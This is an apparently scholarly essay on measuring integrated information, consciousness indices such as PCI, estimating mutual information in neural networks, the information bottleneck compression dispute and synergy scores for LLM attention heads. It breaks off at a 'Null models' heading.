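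The list shrinks this far only because Tegmark requires certain properties, and researchers disagree about which properties are desirable. Tegmark rejects one group of measures because they are zero for every deterministic system, but the 2025 revision of integrated information theory gives deterministic networks a φs of zero. Tegmark keeps stochastic interaction, but Mediano and colleagues do not recommend it. The two measures Tegmark keeps from the previous section, stochastic interaction and Φ*, can also give different results. If two bits always equal each other but take a new random value at every step, stochastic interaction is 1 bit and Φ* is 0. Tegmark calls it debatable whether such shared noise should count as integration.

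For typical systems, however, many of these choices make little difference. In Tegmark's simulations, three ways of constructing the disconnected version usually gave similar values. Φ* was also close to the measure related to stochastic interaction in 3,000 random examples. The change from version 2.0 to 3.0 of the theory had a larger effect. Tests by Nilsen and colleagues showed that the two versions agree only weakly from state to state. A claim that a measure "tracks Φ" therefore needs to specify the version, although this disagreement does not make either version indefinite.

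### How version 4.0 settles the choices

Albantakis and colleagues reply that the information measure in version 4.0 is not arbitrary. They require a measure that is zero only when a system makes no difference, and that reflects the power of one specific state over another. It must also rise when the system gains noiseless units and fall when it gains units that are pure noise. The intrinsic difference is the only measure that satisfies these conditions. It also needs no distance between states, which removes one of Barrett and Mediano's three problems.

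The uniqueness result depends on accepting its conditions. Albantakis and colleagues derive these from the theory's axioms about experience, but they acknowledge that the theory could be wrong if that translation is unsound or not unique. They also note that their formula for causes is not strictly an intrinsic difference, because it takes one of its terms from Bayes' rule. The uniqueness result therefore does not directly cover the cause half of the calculation.

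For most ties, version 4.0 follows the principle that "what exists is what exists the most". If several cause or effect states of a system tie, it selects the one with the highest φs, and if they still tie, the one that gives the highest Φ. It also uses Φ to choose between tied purviews. Any options that remain have the same Φ, so the value is definite. The exception is overlapping systems. If units A and B together have the same top φs as B and C, neither pair qualifies, and the search moves on to the next-best system that has no such tie. Hanson and Walker's lists of values apply to version 3.0 and do not carry over to a version with rules for ties, though another theorist might prefer different rules.

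Memory and continuous states remain in dispute. Albantakis and colleagues begin with a finite set of smallest units, assume an experimenter can put them in any state, and build coarser grainings from them. They acknowledge this may be incompatible with current physics. Barrett and colleagues think it is, because the most successful physical theories describe continuous fields. They also say nobody has investigated how to search all the possible grainings.

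The argument that there is nothing to track therefore holds for brains, at least until someone shows that Φ has a value there, but not for small on-off networks with a known transition matrix. In those networks, Φ has a definite value in version 4.0, and also in version 3.0 once a complete rule for ties is stated. A stated convention is enough for testing a proxy but not for claiming that Φ is the quantity of consciousness, because how much someone experiences should not depend on a convention.

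Some uses of a proxy also don't require Φ to have a single definite value. The pair of copying units in Hanson and Walker's collection has a Φ of 1, while the yeast model has a Φ between 0 and 0.83. A proxy that ranks the copying units higher is therefore right whichever value we use for the yeast model. But under version 3.0 there is no definite answer to whether the yeast model's Φ is zero, so no proxy can answer that question correctly.

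### Measures that do without Φ

The other assumption, that a measure is useful only if it tracks Φ, has fewer defenders among people who develop practical measures. Anil Seth, who worked on the comparison of six measures, acknowledges in NeuroBanter's *Be careful what you measure* that the results may not apply to current versions of the theory. But Seth calls the decision to put applicability to real data first "a feature, not a bug", and expects such measures to be useful in physics and engineering as well as in research on consciousness.

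Barrett and Mediano take a similar view. Practical measures that use observed frequencies can be applied to systems with memory and to continuous signals, provided the statistics stay the same over time. But they do not think observed frequencies could repair Φ itself, since a recording never includes everything a system could have done. They suggest testing whether the practical measures correlate with consciousness.

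Barrett and colleagues connect this to a distinction between strong and weak forms of integrated information theory. The strong form identifies consciousness with the theory's quantities in every physical system, so those quantities must have definite values. Under the weak form, researchers look for measurable properties of brain activity that go along with consciousness in particular settings and help explain it. A researcher who holds only the weak form can use a measure that has no exact relation to Φ.

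### An index of consciousness for patients

The best-known example is the perturbational complexity index, or PCI. Researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse through the skull and record the brain's electrical response for about 300 milliseconds. They estimate where in the cortex the activity arose and mark each location at each moment as significantly active (1) or not (0). The index is the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the resulting table, adjusted to a common scale. A response that stays near the site of the pulse, or looks the same everywhere, compresses well and scores low.

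Casali and colleagues introduced the index in 2013. According to *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness*, they found values of 0.19 to 0.31 in patients in a vegetative state, who are awake at times but show no signs of awareness, and 0.32 to 0.49 in minimally conscious patients, who show limited but definite signs of awareness. A threshold between the two ranges would have sorted all of these patients correctly, but the ranges are only 0.01 apart, so a few patients in a new sample could easily fall on the wrong side. Barrett and colleagues report that the index is also reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than during waking rest.

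The researchers could obtain these results without calculating Φ because they had an independent outcome to check the index against. Doctors had diagnosed the patients from their behaviour, and the experimenters knew whether a volunteer was awake or anaesthetised. Neither judgement used the index, so the index could have failed to match them.

The outcome is imperfect because a patient who is conscious but unable to move or follow instructions may be diagnosed as vegetative. When a patient with that diagnosis has a high PCI, either the index or the diagnosis may be wrong. An accurate index would be most valuable for these patients, and *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (Sinitsyn, Poydasheva et al., 2020) applies PCI to them.

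Other researchers have replaced the magnetic pulse with sounds, which are cheaper and easier to use. In *Assessing the state of consciousness for individual patients using complex, statistical stimuli*, the complexity of the response to a change in the sound predicted patients' state of consciousness substantially better than the ordinary averaged brain response did. Combining the complexity score with the size of one wave in the averaged response worked best, and could distinguish individual patients in the presumed conscious group from those in the presumed unconscious group. That is a good reason to use the combined score in a clinic, but not a reason to think it is closer to Φ than the complexity score alone.

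### Stand-ins and predictors

Researchers can therefore validate a measure as a stand-in or as a predictor. They validate a stand-in by comparing it with the target quantity, which must have a definite value in the test cases. They validate a predictor by comparing it with an independently observable outcome, such as wakefulness, and do not need the target quantity. If theorists redefine Φ, a measure used as a stand-in for it needs a new test, but the measure's accuracy in predicting wakefulness does not change.

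Researchers sometimes treat results obtained with a proxy as if they were results about Φ itself. Albantakis and colleagues write that human studies have used "a crude approximation of Φ" to classify people as conscious or unconscious, and they count this as substantial support for the prediction that Φ is high in conscious states. But as Nilsen and colleagues point out, a result obtained with a proxy counts for or against the theory only to the extent that the proxy accurately estimates Φ. Barrett and colleagues add that proxies of this type reflect at most two of the six properties that the theory considers fundamental to experience. In their view, the PCI results fit weaker forms of the theory equally well, and arguably also rival theories of consciousness.

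Moderate correlations are not enough to fill the gap. If an index has a correlation of a with consciousness and b with Φ, the correlation between Φ and consciousness can be as low as

ab − √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)].

In small networks, Lempel-Ziv complexity correlated with peak Φ at about 0.7. If an index correlated at 0.7 with both Φ and consciousness, the correlation between Φ and consciousness could be as low as 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02. The index could therefore predict consciousness fairly well and track Φ fairly well even if Φ were unrelated to consciousness. If both of the index's correlations were 0.9, the lowest possible correlation between Φ and consciousness would be 0.62.

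The same distinction limits what one can conclude from Seth's defence of practical measures. A measure that can be computed from real recordings can be tested as a predictor, which is impossible for Φ in a brain. But the simulations by Mediano and colleagues had neither an exact Φ nor an independent outcome to compare the six measures with, so they do not validate any of them as an approximation to Φ or as a predictor. Anyone who wants to use one of these measures on patients still has to show that it distinguishes between patients whose states are already known.

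## Estimating mutual information inside neural networks

Researchers who study artificial neural networks use mutual information to measure how much a layer's activity reveals about the input or the correct answer. Unlike Φ, mutual information has a settled definition, and it was easy to calculate in the two-bit examples because every probability was specified. In a trained network, however, researchers usually have only a sample of inputs and the activity each produces, so they have to estimate the mutual information.

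### What no estimator can guarantee

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on how much mutual information any method can guarantee from a finite sample. Suppose a method takes N samples of two variables and returns a number B that, for every possible joint distribution, is no greater than the true mutual information with a probability of at least 0.99. Then for any distribution and any N of at least 50, B is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with a probability of at least 0.96. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

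For a million samples, the ceiling is 2 × 13.8 + 5, or about 33 nats, which is 47 bits. Doubling the number of samples raises it by only 2 bits, so guaranteeing 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples. An uncompressed colour image of 32 by 32 pixels takes up 24,576 bits, so a layer could carry far more information about its input than we could certify with any realistic number of samples.

The proof relies on rare parts of a distribution that a sample is likely to miss. The simplest version concerns the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(p‖q), of which mutual information is a special case. It replaces q with a mixture that draws from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise. Every outcome has at least 1/N times its probability under p, so the divergence of p from the mixture is at most ln N, however large D(p‖q) was. But there is at least a 25% chance that none of N draws from the mixture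 comes from p, and the sample then looks exactly like one from q. A method that must be right about the mixture 99% of the time can therefore give a value above ln N for q in at most 4% of samples.

The bound of 2 ln N + 5 rests on a related argument about values so rare that none of them appears twice. Suppose a million draws from a variable are all different. The variable might have 10¹⁴ equally likely values, which would give an entropy of 46.5 bits and an expected 0.005 repeated pairs. It might instead have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally likely values and an entropy of 1,000 bits. The absence of repeats is consistent with both. Since mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, the same limit applies to any guarantee about mutual information.

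This limit applies only to guarantees. An estimate of 200 bits may be correct, but we cannot establish that from the sample alone without further assumptions. If the two variables are jointly Gaussian, for example, their mutual information depends only on their correlations, which are much easier to estimate, but the guarantee then depends on the Gaussian assumption being true. McAllester and Stratos also propose a method without a guarantee, which estimates two entropies separately and subtracts one from the other. Each estimate is an upper bound on an entropy, and such bounds are not subject to this limit, but the difference between them is neither an upper nor a lower bound on mutual information.

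The ceiling matters much less for information about the correct class. If a network sorts pictures into ten equally common classes, no layer can carry more than log₂ 10 (≈ 3.3) bits about the class.

### How the main estimators work

The simplest estimator divides the range of each variable into bins, counts how often each combination of bins occurs, and puts the observed frequencies into the formula. It needs many samples for each combination. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) tested the counting step on independent on-off units with 1,000 samples. Each unit that is on half the time adds one bit to the true entropy, but the estimates began to fall short at about eight units and levelled off near log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, because nearly every sample showed a different pattern. By the paper's rule, 10,000 test images are enough for a layer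 of only ten on-off units.

Nearest-neighbour methods estimate the density of the data from the distance between each sample and its nearest neighbours. They need no fixed bins, but in many dimensions even the nearest neighbours are far away. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) give a rough argument for why such methods fail. If the finest detail in the joint distribution is a tenth as wide as the full range, and the two variables have ten dimensions in total, an accurate estimate needs far more than 10¹⁰ samples.

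Variational estimators train a second network, called a critic, to tell real pairs of x and y from shuffled pairs, in which x and y come from different samples. For any function T(x,y),

I(X;Y) ≥ (average of T over real pairs) − ln (average of eᵀ over shuffled pairs)

and the best possible T makes the two sides equal. An estimator called MINE trains the critic to make the right-hand side as large as possible. Because of the exponential, a few rare shuffled pairs can dominate the second average, and a finite sample may contain none of them. McAllester and Stratos traced an error in the original case for MINE to this term, since its developers had concluded that a moderate number of samples would be enough. InfoNCE, a more stable variant, trains the critic to pick the true partner out of a batch. It can never return more than the logarithm of the batch size, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128.

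Diffusion-based estimators such as MINDE add noise to X in small steps and train a network to remove it, with and without Y as an input. The more Y reveals about X, the more the two sets of corrections differ, and adding up the squared differences over all noise levels gives the mutual information. This avoids the exponential average, but the network has to learn the whole distribution of X, including the parts unrelated to Y.

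### Two recent tests

In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) compared these methods, except binning, on data with known mutual information. No class of estimator was best in every case. Nearest-neighbour methods were the most accurate on low-dimensional data and needed the least computation. Variational estimators worked with as few as 500 samples when the mutual information was low, but could not reach high values. Diffusion-based estimators did best at high values, but they needed the most data and tended to overestimate when they had too little.

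Some tests used pairs of pictures from the same class, so the two pictures shared only their class, which amounts to 2.3 nats of information. The table gives the errors for raw pictures of handwritten digits (MNIST) and for photographs (CIFAR-10) that another network had first reduced to 16 numbers each.

| Estimator | Class | Error on raw digits (nats) | Error on reduced photographs (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
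| KSG | Nearest neighbour | Too slow to finish | 0.00 |
| InfoNCE | Variational | Too slow to finish | 0.01 |
| MINE | Variational | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| MINDE-C | Diffusion-based | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| MINDE-J | Diffusion-based | Numerically unstable | 6.50 |

Foresti and colleagues conclude that compressing the data first is worthwhile even for neural estimators, which should in theory find the relevant features on their own. But compression can only remove information, so this works when the compressing network keeps the information the two variables share. A network that extracts useful features from photographs probably keeps information about the class of each image, but may discard much else.

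An estimator can also fail because of features of the data that don't affect the true value. In one test, two sets of 64-dimensional variables both had a mutual information of 128 nats. The second set was the first with each number rescaled to turn a bell-shaped distribution into a flat one. MINDE-C estimated about 100 nats for the first set and 50 for the second. A researcher who compared two layers this way could mistake a difference in the distribution of their activity for a difference in information.

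More data may not help when mutual information is high, because tiny numerical errors then cause large errors in the estimate. For two Gaussian variables, lowering the correlation from 0.999999 to 0.999998 reduces the mutual information from 6.56 to 6.21 nats. That change in correlation is only about ten times the rounding error of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic.

The protocol by Abdelaleem and colleagues applies to a narrower class of data. It assumes that X and Y may have hundreds of dimensions but depend on each other through only a few, as when two pictures share nothing but the digit they show. It has four main steps:

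- Train the critic while tracking its estimate on held-out data, stop where that estimate peaks, and record the estimate for the training data at that point.
- Repeat this with a critic that compresses X and Y into more and more dimensions, until the estimate stops rising.
- Split the data into two, three and up to ten equal parts, and estimate the mutual information in each part.
- If the estimates change in a straight line with the number of parts, extend the line to an infinite sample and report that value with an error range. If they do not, report a failure.

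In one test, 500-dimensional variables shared 4 bits through ten underlying dimensions, and the protocol estimated this almost exactly from 256 samples. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows up to 23 bits for that many samples and applies only to methods that make no assumptions. When the same 4 bits were spread over 100 or 500 underlying dimensions, the estimates stayed too low even with about 100,000 samples. For noisy pictures of digits, the protocol gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from about 16,000 pairs; the true value was 3.32.

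Most estimators return a number even when it is meaningless, so a method that can detect its own failures is an advance. But a straight line rules out only some errors. Abdelaleem and colleagues caution that the estimate can still be wrong if the critic is too simple or its training is unstable. The assumption that the two variables share only a few dimensions is also more plausible for a layer and a class label than for a layer and its entire input.

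### The claim that networks learn by compressing

The best-known dispute in this field was about information on the entire input. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tracked how much information a layer's activity T carried about the input X and the correct label Y during training. They plotted I(X;T) against I(T;Y) and called the plot the information plane. Their network learned to sort 4,096 patterns of 12 bits into two classes. Its hidden units used the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided that range into 30 bins to estimate mutual information.

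Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported two phases of training. In a short fitting phase, the layers gained information about the label. In a much longer compression phase, they lost information about the input while keeping what they had about the label. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that the second phase explains why deep networks generalise, or perform well on unseen examples, since a network cannot rely on irrelevant details it has discarded. If this were right, a falling I(X;T) would be a sign of healthy learning that one could look for inside a model.

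In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues challenged the claim by repeating the experiment with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. The network learned the task about as well but showed no compression. They concluded that compression came from tanh units saturating, which means their outputs get close to −1 or 1. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen give a history of the exchange in *Information Bottleneck* (2021).

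Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied during the public review of that paper that its authors "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", and showed a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe and colleagues then tried two other estimators and still found no compression. Lorenzen and colleagues list 21 studies, of which six found a compression phase, six found none (including one co-authored by Shwartz-Ziv) and nine had mixed results.

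Part of the disagreement came from how the activations were binned. For the ReLU network, Saxe and colleagues used one set of equal-width bins reaching up to the largest activation in all of training. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) pointed out that the largest activation can differ a hundredfold between layers and stages of training, so almost all of a layer's activity may fall into the lowest bin. They chose new bins for each layer and stage, with equal numbers of distinct values in each bin. With these bins, some ReLU networks compressed and others did not, though they differed only in their random starting weights. Averaged over 50 networks, the ReLU results were nearly flat. Networks with several other non-saturating activation functions did compress on average.

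### What the bins measured

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, identified a deeper problem. The networks in these experiments are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activity. For discrete values, H(T|X), the uncertainty about T once X is known, is therefore zero, and I(X;T) equals H(T). If the 4,096 inputs are equally likely and no two of them produce exactly the same activity, H(T) is log₂ 4,096, or 12 bits, throughout training, whatever the weights are. If the inputs vary continuously, I(X;T) is generally infinite, because the exact activity of even one unit has infinitely many digits. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, conclude that the rises and falls in the published plots could not have been changes in mutual information.

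The binned estimate can fall when a unit's outputs move closer together, even if the mutual information stays the same. Suppose the input X is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the unit computes tanh(wX). With a weight w of 0.5, the outputs are −0.76, −0.46, 0.46 and 0.76, which fall into four different bins out of 30, so the binned estimate is 2 bits. If training raises w to 3, the outputs for 1 and 2 become 0.995 and 0.99999, which share the top bin, while the two negative outputs share the bottom one. The estimate falls to 1 bit, but the true mutual information is still 2 bits because the four outputs are still different.

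A ReLU unit with the same inputs outputs 0, 0, w and 2w. It maps both negative inputs to 0 and keeps the other two apart whatever the weight, so the true mutual information and an estimate with fine enough bins both stay at 1.5 bits. In a layer of many ReLU units, different units usually merge different inputs, so the layer's combined output can still differ for every input.

The binned value therefore measured clustering, or how closely the activity for different inputs bunches together. In the terms used for proxies of Φ, it was a heuristic measure that researchers had mistaken for an estimator of mutual information. Finer bins would have brought it closer to the true mutual information and made the compression disappear, but more data would not have corrected it.

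Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to the output of every unit so that I(X;T) would change with the weights. The noise makes nearby activities hard to tell apart, so I(X;T) is finite and falls when activities move together. They developed an estimator with proven accuracy for this case and found that such networks sometimes compress, as the activities for inputs of the same class gather into clusters. The original experiments had therefore detected a real change during training, although it was not a loss of information. However, the amount of noise determines which differences between activities count, and nothing in an ordinary network fixes that amount.

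### Exact values in quantised networks

Lorenzen and colleagues removed the estimation error. They trained quantised networks, whose units can output only 256 different values. Each layer receives only the rounded values from the layer before, whereas binning activations afterwards discards differences that the network still uses. They then passed all 4,096 inputs through the network and counted how often each pattern of activity occurred. The resulting mutual information is exact because these are the only inputs on which the task is defined.

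Lorenzen and colleagues trained each kind of network 50 times. The output layer showed fitting followed by compression in both the tanh and the ReLU networks. Of the hidden layers in both networks, only the last one in the tanh network showed compression. The compression that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported was therefore not purely an artefact of binning, and Saxe and colleagues were right that it depends on the type of unit. Lorenzen and colleagues acknowledge that they had hoped to resolve the controversy but could not.

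They also confirmed that binning can give misleading estimates. With 30 bins, a later layer of an ordinary ReLU network appeared to hold more information about the label than the layer that feeds it, which is impossible.

Exact calculation did not make the measure much more useful for realistic networks. On handwritten digits, Lorenzen and colleagues had to force all the information through a layer of two units before I(X;T) changed noticeably. That network showed slight compression but was only about 90% accurate. In wider networks, which exceeded 95% accuracy, I(X;T) stayed at its maximum in nearly every layer throughout training. The result also depends on the rounding. With 16 possible values per unit instead of 256, the networks lost more information and learned the task less well. With full 32-bit precision, they lost almost no information.

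Nothnagel and Geiger object that even quantised networks have too many possible states for reliable estimates. Eight units with 256 values each have about 10¹⁹ joint states, which by their rule would require about 10³⁵ samples. The objection is fair for the digit results, where the pictures are only a sample of all possible pictures. It does not affect the exact results for the 4,096 patterns, because those patterns are the whole population.

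### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers still treat the two phases as established. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) describes fitting followed by compression as the normal course of training and compares its timing with that of other changes during learning. But *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) emphasises that the evidence for a compression phase is inconsistent, and that networks can compress or generalise without doing the other. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (October 2026) still introduces the subject by describing its conflicting results.

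In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) replaced I(X;T) with a measure based on synergy between the input features. They tested five types of unit and found compression only for tanh with the standard measure, but for all five with the new one. This makes the theory more uniform, but it does not show that the original claim was right, because that claim was about a different quantity. They still estimate the new measure with bins, on the grounds that they need trends and not exact values, but earlier binning got the trends wrong. Chelombiev and colleagues had used adaptive bins and found compression in the standard measure for Swish, one of the five types.

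The most careful recent test is by Nothnagel and Geiger, who trained 375 networks with on-off units on four datasets. On-off activity makes the mutual information finite without binning, and they concentrated on layers small enough for reliable estimates. They defined compression as the percentage by which I(X;T) had fallen from its peak by the end of training. In most experiments, it fell by at least 25%. In the examples they plot, however, the peak came at the start of training, when random weights produce random patterns. Their definition is therefore looser than one that requires compression to be a second phase after fitting.

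They also tested whether networks that retained less information about the input were more accurate on held-out data. Across 19 combinations of dataset, network type and layer, the Spearman correlation between retained information and accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86. Compressed networks were significantly more accurate in four combinations and significantly less accurate in 12, although two of those 12 involve layers too wide for reliable estimates. The networks within each combination differed in how strongly the training procedure penalised large weights, which may have influenced both retained information and accuracy. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that the results are mixed because a layer can compress by discarding either irrelevant details or information the task requires.

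Chelombiev and colleagues had found a positive link between compression and generalisation only in the last layer. Together, these results undermine most of the original proposal. Compression occurs in many networks but not all, and a fall in I(X;T) does not imply that the network will generalise better.

### Information that a limited observer can use

Mutual information assumes an observer who can exploit any pattern, however intricate. This is why it is so hard to estimate, and also why it says so little about a deterministic network, since such an observer could work out the input from almost any layer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues proposed an alternative in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* (2020). They first choose a set V of predictors that the observer is able to use, such as all logistic regressions or all neural networks of a certain size. The usable information,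 or V-information, from X to Y is then

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average of −log₂ p that any predictor in the set V can achieve when it sees X, where p is the probability it gives to the correct value of Y. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that do not see X. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X) is the ordinary mutual information between X and Y.

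Suppose two units in a layer are independent fair bits and the label is their exclusive-or, the standard example of synergy. The layer's mutual information with the label is 1 bit. But logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, can do no better than guess, so the usable information for logistic regression is 0. If the next layer has a unit that computes the exclusive-or, logistic regression can read the label from that unit, and usable information rises to 1 bit. Mutual information with the label stays at 1 bit because it can never increase from one layer to the next, so it doesn't reflect the fact that the label has become easier to read.

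The other advantage is that usable information can be estimated with far fewer assumptions about the data. Interpretability researchers already train probes, which are small models that predict a property from a layer's activity. Suppose the property is a balanced yes-or-no question, so that H_V(Y) is 1 bit, and a trained probe has an average loss of 0.3 bits on 10,000 new examples. The estimated usable information is then 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 bits. If the loss on a single example cannot exceed 10 bits, a standard inequality limits the sampling error to about 0.15 bits with 99% confidence. The usable information is therefore at least about 0.55 bits, and this calculation does not depend on the number of units in the layer. The true value may be higher, because training may not have found the best probe in V.

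However, the quantity being estimated now depends on V, the chosen set of predictors, so two teams that choose different sets can correctly report different values for the same layer. If V is large, the estimate may also include the results of computation done by the probe rather than the layer, and a probe's success in reading a property does not show that the network uses that property. If V is small, the estimate can miss information that the layer contains. In the exclusive-or example, logistic regression finds no information in the first layer, but a predictor that can also multiply the two units together extracts the whole bit.

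## Synergy scores for the parts of language models

Attention heads in a language model rarely work alone, so interpretability researchers want to know which of them combine information. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) measured synergy between pairs of heads and concluded that the middle layers of language models form a "synergistic core" like one neuroscientists have described in the human brain. They also disabled and retrained the high-scoring parts to see how this affected the model.

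### Integrated information decomposition

The scores are based on integrated information decomposition, which Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2025) set out in *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*. The method divides the information two units carry from one step to the next into the 16 kinds of flow described earlier, one for each combination of how the units hold the information now and how they hold it at the next step.

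Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use two of these terms. Syn→Syn is information that one can read only from both units together, both now and at the next step. The standard example is the earlier pair of random bits, which preserves only its parity (whether the bits are equal or different) and has a Syn→Syn of 1 bit. Red→Red is information that one can read from each unit alone at both times.

The first step in calculating the terms is to find how much information each way of reading the present shares with each way of reading the future. Nine of these 16 quantities are ordinary mutual information, and the other seven require a rule for redundancy.

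### From head outputs to a ranking

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues gave each model 60 prompts, ranging from grammar corrections to short stories, and had it generate 100 tokens in reply to each. At every token they recorded the length (the L2 norm) of each head's output vector. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, they used experts instead of heads. Experts are sub-networks, and the model sends each token to only some of them.

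They calculated Syn→Syn and Red→Red for every pair of units and averaged each unit's values over all its partners. They ranked the units by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other. In models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek families, the middle layers came out as the most synergistic, and the early and late layers as the most redundant. They also tested Pythia-1B, whose developers published snapshots throughout its training. The pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually.

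Two experiments tested whether the high-scoring units matter more. In the first, the team switched units off one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and measured how far the model's next-token predictions moved from those of the intact model. This changed the predictions more than switching units off in random order. The second experiment added random noise to the weights of a quarter of the units and tested the model on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most with noise in the most synergistic quarter and least with noise in the most redundant quarter. The paper graphs these results but does not state effect sizes.

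It does give effect sizes for fine-tuning. The team used reinforcement learning to train only half the heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, choosing the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half, with five runs of each. Training the synergistic half gave higher accuracy on MATH, with a Hedges' g of about 1.4 against the random half and 5.0 against the redundant half. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs, so a large g can correspond to a small gain in accuracy if the runs hardly vary. With five runs per group, the usual approximation gives 95% intervals of roughly 0 to 2.8 and 2.5 to 7.5. The advantage is clear over the redundant half but only just significant over the random half.

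Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, showed no significant difference between the three halves. The team suggests that supervised training encourages memorisation, which can happen anywhere in the network, while reinforcement learning encourages generalisation. That is possible, but the two experiments also used different training data.

### What the reported number leaves out

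Several substitutions separate "how the model integrates information" from the reported ranking:

- One number replaces each head's output vector. Two outputs of equal length that point in opposite directions count as the same activity, although they may have opposite effects on the model.
- Pairs replace the whole network. If three bits become random at every step but always keep the same parity (whether an odd or even number of them are on), together they carry 1 bit forward, but every pair scores zero.
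- Tokens replace time. Within one token, a head in a late layer already receives the output of earlier layers, but the analysis only relates one token to the next. Heads can also read from all earlier tokens, whereas the decomposition covers two successive steps.
- A chosen redundancy rule replaces the undefined notion of "the same information".
- A finite sample replaces the model's full behaviour. Each reply provides only 99 transitions between tokens, and the 60 prompts are a small selection of what people ask.
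- Ranks replace amounts. Even a network with almost no synergy has a most synergistic layer, so the ranking shows where synergy is relatively high and not how much there is.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the vector's length is a simplification and that larger standard benchmarks would allow a more rigorous test. They also left out the multilayer perceptrons, which contain a large share of a model's parameters, and lacked the resources to test whether targeting synergistic heads helps when a model is trained from scratch.

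The study is less clear about which redundancy rule it used. Its methods section gives the formula for I_min, which finds the smaller amount of information that either source gives about each possible value of the target, then averages these amounts. But *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) reports that the study used the minimum rule, which compares only the two sources' total information. Rosas is an author of both papers. The scores also came from software by Mediano and colleagues, whose own calculations use the minimum rule and, as a check, a rule called common change in surprisal. The study therefore almost certainly used the minimum rule, and the printed formula is a mistake. Both rules give the same answer in the next example.

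### Two disconnected bits

Take two independent fair bits that each copy themselves and never influence each other. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, define the information common to both present bits and both next bits as the smallest of the four mutual informations between a present bit and a next bit. Here that is zero, because neither bit predicts the other. The minimum rule and ordinary mutual information supply the other 15 quantities, in bits:

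| Present state | Common to both next bits | First next bit | Second next bit | Next pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common to both bits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second bit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pair | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Synergy is the information the pair gives, minus what each bit gives, plus what is common to both, because the subtraction removes that twice. Applying this across each row gives 1, 0, 0 and 1. Applying it down those four results gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. Syn→Syn is therefore 2 bits, which equals all the information the pair carries forward, even though the bits are independent of each other. The other 15 terms sum to zero, since four are +1, four are −1 and seven are zero.

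The error comes from the two 1s in the corners of the table, where the minimum rule again treats two separate bits as the same one. Both corners and Syn→Syn are 0 under Griffith and Koch's rule, and also under common change in surprisal, which Mediano and colleagues used to check the minimum rule. They found a correlation of 0.95 between those two rules across 1,053 datasets, but this was for a revised measure of integrated information, not for Syn→Syn.

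A positive score is defensible because the parity of the two bits persists and neither bit alone reveals it. But this justifies a score of at most 1 bit, and it implies that two units can have persistent synergy without interacting. The disconnected pair also scores twice as high as the parity-preserving pair.

For any two independent units, the minimum rule makes Syn→Syn equal to twice the information that the less predictable unit carries about its own next state. The effect is large in continuous signals too. For the disconnected and connected pairs of Gaussian nodes compared earlier, with independent noise, the scores are:

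| Pair of nodes | Syn→Syn (bits) | Red→Red (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected | 1.47 | 0 |
| Connected | 0.13 | 0.31 |

A ranking by synergy minus redundancy would put the disconnected pair first on both counts. A high raw score may therefore mean only that a head's activity is steady from one token to the next and unrelated to that of other heads. Such a head may well be useful, but these properties are close to the opposite of integration.

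### What the untrained model rules out

The comparison with untrained snapshots of Pythia-1B shows that the transformer architecture alone does not produce the pattern, but the pattern may still have a cause other than integration. Training also changes how steady each head's activity is and how similar it is to other heads' activity. If heads in the middle layers became steadier and more distinct during training, the same curve would appear.

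A simple control could distinguish between these explanations. It would pair one head's activity during the model's reply to one prompt with the other head's activity during the reply to a different prompt, then recalculate the scores. Each head would keep its own steadiness, but any interaction between the two would be gone. If the middle layers still ranked highest, the ranking would not be evidence of interaction. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report no such control, although it would require only their existing recordings.

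### Null models

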